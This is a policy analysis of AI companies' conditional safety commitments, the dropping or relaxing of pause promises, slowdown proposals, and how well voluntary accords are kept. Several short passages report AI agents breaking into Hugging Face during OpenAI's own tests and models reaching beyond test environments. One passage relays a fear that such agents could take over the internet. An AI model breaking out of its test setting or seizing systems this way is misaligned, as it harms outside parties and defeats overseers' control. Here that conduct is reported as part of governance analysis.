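How much the first condition restrains OpenAI depends on the type of harm. Attackers may need only one unguarded model, in which case the first careless release adds most of the risk. If that release raised the chance of a serious attack from 1 to 10 percent, and a second unguarded model would raise it to 11 percent, OpenAI could argue that lowering its own safeguards adds little risk. The argument fails if the danger is that each developer may lose control of its own model. In the earlier example, where each developer has a 5 percent chance of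 causing a catastrophe, the second defector adds 4.8 percentage points, almost as much as the first.

The third condition limits how far safeguards can fall. If every developer had this clause, none could use it to fall below the first defector's level, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it was responding to. The conditional cooperators in the earlier example had no such limit and followed one another down towards zero. But if the first defector has no safeguards, even very weak ones would satisfy the condition.

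Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions don't apply to that judgment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary, but it wouldn't have to announce that it had lowered a requirement.

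In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It announced in August that it would revise the framework, so the clause on rivals may change.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

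Anthropic replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

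Anthropic says it dropped the promise because it expected rivals to defect, not because one had. The change resembles the earlier weakest-link example, in which a small loss of confidence could end cooperation before anyone defected. However, Anthropic kept many of its precautions.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Regardless of its rivals, Anthropic will keep its protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, and it will publish a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes safety goals, but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. Its recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to stop the best-resourced states from stealing the most capable models. Anthropic won't commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

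Its remaining promises to delay apply only to what it calls highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have caused a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, such as a doubling of its pace. An appendix sets out three situations:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
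|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay as needed until it does |
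| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table omits the situation that matters most for unravelling, in which a competitor is ahead or close behind and cannot make a strong case for safety. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, though it says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

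If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its models add little to the risk that others already create, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. When the comparison with rivals is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

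Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions and must disclose that each redaction exists. If a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions leave out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a fuller version and comment publicly.

### Who has to prove what

If a rival hides what it is doing, OpenAI keeps its safeguards, because its policy leaves them in place until it confirms that a rival has been careless. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors takes effect only once it has strong evidence that they are careful, so in the same situation Anthropic has no duty to delay under that promise.

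Strong evidence about every competitor may be hard to get. If each of four competitors independently had an 80 percent chance of providing it, all four would do so only 41 percent of the time. With nine competitors, that would fall to 13 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment.

Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads has a different weakness. A competitor can end it without defecting by getting close enough, however careful that competitor is. If that competitor and everyone else near the frontier are demonstrably careful, the promise to match competitors applies instead. Otherwise, neither promise applies.

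### Why these clauses are not simple thresholds

In Granovetter's model, a party's threshold is the number of defections at which it quits. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's relies on such a count. One careless rival is enough to let OpenAI lower its safeguards, and a second with equally weak safeguards makes no difference. One careless competitor near the frontier also releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others, even if all the rest are careful.

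It still matters which rival defects. OpenAI's clause requires the rival's model to reach the High or Critical threshold, but not to be as capable as OpenAI's own. A developer three months behind, as Raschka estimated Moonshot to be, could reach a given threshold about three months after the leaders. If it released the model's weights, users might be able to remove any safeguards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower like this does no harm until it catches up, but under OpenAI's clause it could give the leader grounds to relax its own safeguards before then.

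A company that is permitted to relax its safeguards may not do so. Suppose all ten developers had OpenAI's clause and one of them released an unguarded model. If each of the other nine had a 20 percent chance of using its permission, 1.8 of them would lower their safeguards on average, and there would be a 13 percent chance that none would. These figures assume that the nine decide independently, but managers who want to keep an expensive safeguard may find it harder to defend after two competitors have publicly relaxed theirs.

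Because OpenAI must acknowledge any use of the clause, a reduction in safeguards made under it should leave a public record. In August 2026, OpenAI instead became more cautious and announced a slowdown. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of the company's own tests, and to signs that an unreleased model, Astra, was reaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

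OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. It also added monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. None of these steps depended on what rivals did.

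The episode also shows that a rule can require a lot of judgment even when it doesn't depend on what rivals do. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be at that level, and it let some work on the model continue under stricter controls. It also decided that it needed to go beyond the current framework.

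Anthropic made its largest relaxation by rewriting its policy rather than by using a clause in it. The chief executive and the responsible officer can propose a new version, which the board approves after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish it by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the last four made much smaller changes than the first. Because a company can rewrite its conditions, readers can only partly predict from them how it would respond to a defector.

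### Fragile or credible

Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw OpenAI's clause as a weakness when the framework came out, citing Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. Under such a clause, one careless company could give several others a reason to do less, and those companies would decide for themselves whether the condition had been met, even though they would save money if it had.

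A promise to adopt a safety measure whatever rivals do also has a weakness. In the linear public goods game, a developer that adopts the measure alone is worse off, and the others still gain by defecting, so its promise does little to change their behaviour.

If each of the ten developers instead promises to adopt the measure only if the other nine do, the promises work like a minimum participation rule of ten, without a treaty. No developer risks adopting the measure alone, but one refusal, or one mistaken belief that someone has refused, releases all of them from their promises.

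A conditional promise influences a rival only if the rival expects a reaction and would be hurt by it. OpenAI's clause is weak on both counts. OpenAI says only that it could lower its safeguards, not that it will, and a company that gives its models away may not care if OpenAI does. The clause protects OpenAI from the disadvantage of being cautious alone, but it gives a careless rival little reason to change.

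Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives a company that shows it is careful some assurance that Anthropic won't undercut it on safety. But that assurance disappears if any other company near the frontier fails to show that it is careful too, so the promise is most useful when there are very few competitors.

The record so far partly supports both readings. Anthropic gave up its broadest unconditional promise before a rival had tested it, which suggests that companies don't expect to keep promises that would put only them at a disadvantage. OpenAI's pause is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay by itself. However, the pause followed a failure in OpenAI's own systems, and fixing them presumably benefited OpenAI too, so we can infer little from it about whether a company would slow down for a year mainly to protect others.

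A single defector would do less damage if companies made the most important precautions unconditional and only the more burdensome ones dependent on rivals. Anthropic's policy already does some of this. Laws can also secure some of the unconditional precautions, since a company can't drop a legal duty because a competitor has ignored it. GovAI points out that company frameworks helped shape AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

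### The calls for a coordinated slowdown

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 people from frontier AI companies asked for help in slowing down together. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated research could push AI's capabilities beyond human understanding or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down by itself.

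They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not promise to slow down, or ask anyone else to do so immediately. As individual employees, most of them could not have committed their companies to anything.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he had signed the statement partly because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge matters when each company would slow down if it expected the others to, because people who privately favour a slowdown can't act on it until they know about one another. Schulman also wanted companies to begin designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

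*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that companies needed to slow the growth of capabilities, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in ways that could have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. Amodei feared that similar agents could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

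His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

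Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The second step depends on those companies, and parts of it need government support because they are legally difficult. The third step depends on governments. The steps do not have to happen strictly in order.

The unconditional step lets outsiders see what a company is doing. It doesn't slow development by itself, but it could make a slowdown easier to agree on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when firms learn quickly that a rival has started racing. Evaluators inside every company could also supply the evidence Anthropic needs before its promise to match careful competitors applies. Evaluators at Anthropic alone could reassure its rivals but wouldn't give Anthropic that evidence.

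ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the global agreements Amodei had in mind. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through an international standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

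### How much time the leaders can buy

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make their models behave as intended. He also accepts that the amount companies in democracies can slow down by themselves is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

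These two statements are hard to reconcile unless the followers slow down too. If followers keep moving at full speed, the leaders can delay their own progress by at most their lead, however they spread out the delay. The longest estimate of that lead quoted earlier was ten months.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and worse methods and models to steal. Suppose leaders with a three-month lead drop to half speed, and this slows the followers to three-quarters of their former speed. The followers then take 12 months to catch up, by which time the leaders have delayed their progress by six months. If the followers had kept their full speed, the delay would have been three months. A delay of a year or two would still need either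 a larger effect on the followers or their agreement.

### What the other companies promised

Three other industry leaders responded on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

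Berkowitz described this as the four biggest AI labs endorsing a slower pace, but the statements he quotes from three of them expressed support without committing to a plan. Altman then made a more specific promise. According to ABC News, he called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example. He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address AI safety.

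David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that the appeal was a bid for regulation that favours them, or an election-season ploy. The challenge is a reasonable test of the steps a company can take alone but a poor test of the rest of the plan, because a company willing to slow down with its rivals may still lose by slowing down first.

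By the end of November, OpenAI had moved from agreeing in principle to proposing rules. The Information reported in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it expected OpenAI to find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described pacing as a combination of collective action by developers and government measures to change their incentives and help monitor them.

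A rule that applies to several companies needs something they can all measure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Companies could more easily tell whether a rival had broken a shared numerical limit than a general promise to be careful. But perplexity depends on the text being predicted, so companies would need to use the same test, and someone would have to check unreleased models.

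On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI's abilities exceed people's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared standards. According to the news analysis *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model.

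OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and that shared rules would make it easier to decide when to stop and work on safety because each developer would know its rivals face the same requirements. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer must do to pass it. Until companies settle both, one could go ahead honestly believing it had complied while its rivals concluded that it had defected.

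## Who signed the AI commitments, who stayed out, and what followed

The plans for a shared slowdown are still mostly proposals, but AI developers have been making joint safety commitments since 2023, and at least one major developer has stayed out of each. If a few non-signatories can unravel a voluntary commitment, the signatories' later behavior should show some sign of it.

| Commitment | Companies | What they promised | Penalties |
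|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 a year later | To test models before release, protect unreleased weights and report models' limits | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | To publish risk thresholds and hold back models that exceed them | None |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | 26 on the first list | To document models, respect copyright and manage the most serious risks | Fines for breaking the law behind the code |
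| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | 6 | To set up four layers of controls and audits | None |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November 2026 | 9 or 10 | To disclose risks, support outside evaluation and be able to shut models down | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | No formal signatories | Ten general principles | None |

None of the six seems to have a minimum participation rule, so no company's promise lapses because another refuses to sign.

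Only Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part in all six. In the next table, the EU column shows the first list of signatories, from August 2025. The Dumfries column shows which companies the organisers named as contributors.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul | EU code | White House 2026 | Paris | Dumfries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
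| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not named |
| xAI | No | Yes | In part | Yes | No | Not named |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No | No | No | Not named |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | No | No | No | Not named |

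### What the companies promised

Several of the 2023 promises covered only models more capable than the best available at the time, so a company could sign without changing any product it already sold. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to explain how the company would measure severe risks and which risks it would consider intolerable.

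Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must obey the AI Act whether or not it signs. Signing gives the developer a recognised way to show that it complies. Fines under the act can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Staying out of the code therefore frees a company from much less than staying out of a purely voluntary agreement would. Meta still refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

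Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers in the White House accord:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
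4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The Paris Call has more detailed terms. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut models down even during training and internal use. Developers, governments and researchers also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents.

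In the text that Government.nl published, the parties also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This promise adds little in countries that have no such standards or already require compliance by law. Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits, which makes it hard to tell when a signatory has broken it.

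The Dumfries House Principles are even harder to defect from. They grew out of King Charles's September meeting with AI leaders. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks. According to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), the principles include the ideas that caution at the frontier is common sense and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.

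Sources disagree on whether companies signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies whose staff contributed, but no signatories. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that there is no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. However, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that calls the companies signatories. Companies that helped write the principles have some reason to respect them, but they may not have promised anything.

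### What it meant to stay out

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where other company leaders agreed on the accord, but neither company signed it (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Six weeks later, Microsoft signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta, which had signed the accord, did not.

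Microsoft and Google each promised, in the document it signed, to support some form of outside evaluation. Someone counting non-signatories would still have classed Microsoft as a defector in September and Google as one in November. Not signing doesn't show that either company takes fewer precautions than the signatories.

Diplomacy may have influenced companies' decisions as much as the terms did. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. American companies may have hesitated to sign a declaration that their own government had not signed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed.

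Meta's choices fit the theory of participation better. It rejected the EU code, which is backed by fines, and then its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the White House accord, which has no fines. Stan cites reports that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. A company that writes the first draft can leave out commitments it would find burdensome. The coalition experiments showed a similar trade-off between participation and commitment.

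The largest gap is in China. Zhipu was one of the original Seoul signatories, and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The other main Chinese developers, including Moonshot, are missing from all six lists. In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance, with promises on testing and transparency. A developer missing from the six lists can therefore still have promised similar precautions at home.

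### Looking for a chain reaction

No company appears to have formally withdrawn from any of the six commitments. The two incidents that look most like withdrawals probably weren't.

In March 2025, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed material about the 2023 commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments. The removal came after a new president took office, and Anthropic did not connect it to any company that had stayed out.

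The other incident involves Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among ten companies that signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government's list from the next day omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, and adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the countries. Stanciuc still counted ten companies that evening, so a clerical error seems more likely than a withdrawal.

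The two governments' texts also differ slightly. The Dutch version, like the one in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits it.

Some signatories kept their promises late or loosely. xAI published a draft of its safety framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google denied this, and neither it nor xAI blamed a non-signatory.

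Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause comes closest to unravelling, because Anthropic argued that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace. But it was worried about rivals in general, and most of its closest rivals had signed the Seoul commitments. If this was unravelling, the expectation that signatories wouldn't comply may have contributed as much as the companies that never signed.

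The White House accord has moved in the opposite direction, despite its two prominent absentees. In October, a government task force began work and told developers to report incidents, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports. In December, the six signatories agreed to dates for their promises, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

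| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check its progress |

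The other companies accepted more specific duties even though Microsoft and Amazon stayed out. However, a company could meet most of these deadlines without slowing its development. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and companies could set weak internal standards, much as members of Responsible Care could choose their own targets. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

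### How well companies kept the earlier promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. Companies received credit only for behaviour they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent.

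Companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent. Weight security is the measure closest to a weakest-link good, so these scores would be alarming if they reflected actual security. But a zero shows only that outsiders cannot confirm the company kept its promise, since it may have strong security and keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves.

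The Seoul commitments are simpler to check, because a company either published a safety framework or did not. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. The eight that had not were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

This is the best available evidence about how many non-compliers a voluntary AI commitment can survive. Eight of the 20 signatories failed to do the most concrete thing they had promised, and none of the other 12 gave this as a reason to abandon its own framework. But most of the eight were not close to the frontier, and Inflection and 01.AI had largely stopped competing to build the most capable models. The result fits models in which a defector's position matters more than the number of defectors. It doesn't show what would have happened if Google or OpenAI had refused to publish.

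The frameworks that companies published were also weak by the standards of other industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks, and the frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so the strictness of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

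Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified when they would pause development. The missing pause conditions matter for unravelling because rivals can't tell whether a company has broken a promise to pause if it never said when it would. The Seoul text is less demanding than the 65 criteria, so a company that scored 35 percent did not necessarily break 65 percent of its promises.

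Neither study compares signatories with outsiders, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* includes both. A panel of independent experts grades companies on indicators such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the two editions published in 2025, the overall grades were:

| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Signed the EU code | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
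| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C− | C |
| xAI | Yes | In part | D | D |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | F | D |
| Meta | Yes | No | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | D− |
| Alibaba | No | No | Not graded | D− |

Whether a company signed in Seoul is a poor guide to its grade. The six signatories range from C+ to D−, and one of them, Meta, ended with the same grade as the two non-signatories. Meta slipped between the two editions, while DeepSeek, a non-signatory, improved.

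The EU code separates the companies much better. Every company that signed all of it received a C or higher in December, and no other company did better than a D. But the same three companies already led in July, before the code could have had much effect. The more careful companies were probably more willing to sign a demanding code, rather than becoming more careful because of it.

The index has limitations. It relies heavily on what companies disclose, which favours those that publish in English and answer questionnaires. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules on AI. The difference between a D and a D− is too small to conclude much from.

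### Why there has been so little to unravel

A commitment that costs almost nothing can survive any number of defectors. If the safety measure in the ten-developer example cost 0.2 instead of 1 and still returned 0.3 to every developer, each developer would gain 0.1 by adopting it, even if the other nine refused. If all ten kept such a commitment for years, we would learn nothing about whether they would keep one that cost 1.

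Companies seem to have their own reasons to keep many of the existing promises. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had safety teams and published safety frameworks before they signed the White House accord. According to Mascellino, three of the six signatories had also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. After such an incident, a company has reason to improve its controls whatever Microsoft and Amazon do. The accord might still have changed something for companies with weaker practices.

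When terms are easy to meet, there is also little reason to stay out. Microsoft avoided very little by not signing in Washington, so the signatories had little reason to feel exploited. No non-signatory to these accords has gained the kind of advantage that volunteers in the Amsterdam experiment refused to give an outsider.

When a company weakens a policy, the cause is hard to isolate. Anthropic changed its policy in a year when models were improving quickly, the US government opposed new rules and customers were spending much more on AI. The company's explanation is useful evidence, but companies have a reason to blame their rivals for decisions that also save them money. A company could also react to a non-signatory without saying so, since admitting that it had lowered its standards to keep up would look bad.

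The 2026 accords are also too new for the lack of withdrawals so far to be strong evidence that they are stable. At the start of the second week of December, the White House accord was ten weeks old, the Paris Call was four weeks old and the Dumfries principles had been public for only a few days. If each of the six White House signatories had a 10 percent chance per year of leaving because of an absentee, independently of the others, the chance that none had left after ten weeks would be 89 percent. Even if each had a 50 percent chance per year of leaving, the chance of seeing no departures yet would be 45 percent.

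Companies could also stop complying without leaving, because they have no duty to report most of what the accords cover. The auditors due by the end of December could reveal some of this if they or the companies publish the findings.

### Whether weak accords help

Supporters of the White House accord describe it as a first step. Zuckerberg said it was not "the only thing that we will ever do", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

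A weak accord can become stronger once companies have agreed to something. The White House accord had no timetable in September but five deadlines by early December. The Seoul commitments led 12 companies to adopt written frameworks, some of which might otherwise have come later or not at all. Such frameworks then helped shape laws in Europe and the United States. Legislators can more easily require a practice when several large companies have already shown that they can follow it. The signatories of the Paris Call also said they were building on the Seoul commitments, among other work.

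Even principles without duties could affect what people expect, because employees, investors and journalists can hold a company to a principle it publicly supported. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis valued the Dumfries initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values and international cooperation. But the principles are so general that a company could defend almost any decision as consistent with them.

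Critics reply that voluntary promises reduce the pressure on governments to pass laws. Duball calls the White House accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. He quotes Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race can reduce the harm. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as if it had already achieved its purpose.

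According to the Deccan Herald, Max Tegmark thought the 2025 Paris summit should have turned the existing voluntary commitments into requirements, so that companies had to run safety tests before release and share the results.

The disagreement is partly about how long a weak accord would delay a strong law. Suppose a law would prevent half of the harm AI causes each year but take three years to pass, and an accord would prevent a tenth of the harm until then. Over those three years, the accord would prevent harm equal to 30 percent of one year's total. Each year it delayed the law would allow an additional 40 percent, because the accord would prevent only a tenth of that year's harm instead of half. In this example, the accord does more harm than good if it delays the law by more than nine months. If it brings the law forward, it reduces harm both before the law passes and by making the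 law take effect sooner.

The evidence so far doesn't show which effect is larger. The EU passed its AI Act while companies were making voluntary commitments, and the code gave them a way to comply with the Act. In the United States, the 2023 promises were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, and more than three years later Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. But Trump opposed new rules before the accord existed, and Congress was already divided, so the accord cannot have caused the deadlock.

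It has not ended the debate either. LaCasse reports that lawmakers expect new arguments about AI safety in the next, Democratic-led Congress, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have set out their views on how to regulate AI. In early December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress for immediate legislation and a separate AI regulator. The accord also leaves room for a law, since its signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to make their promises legally binding.
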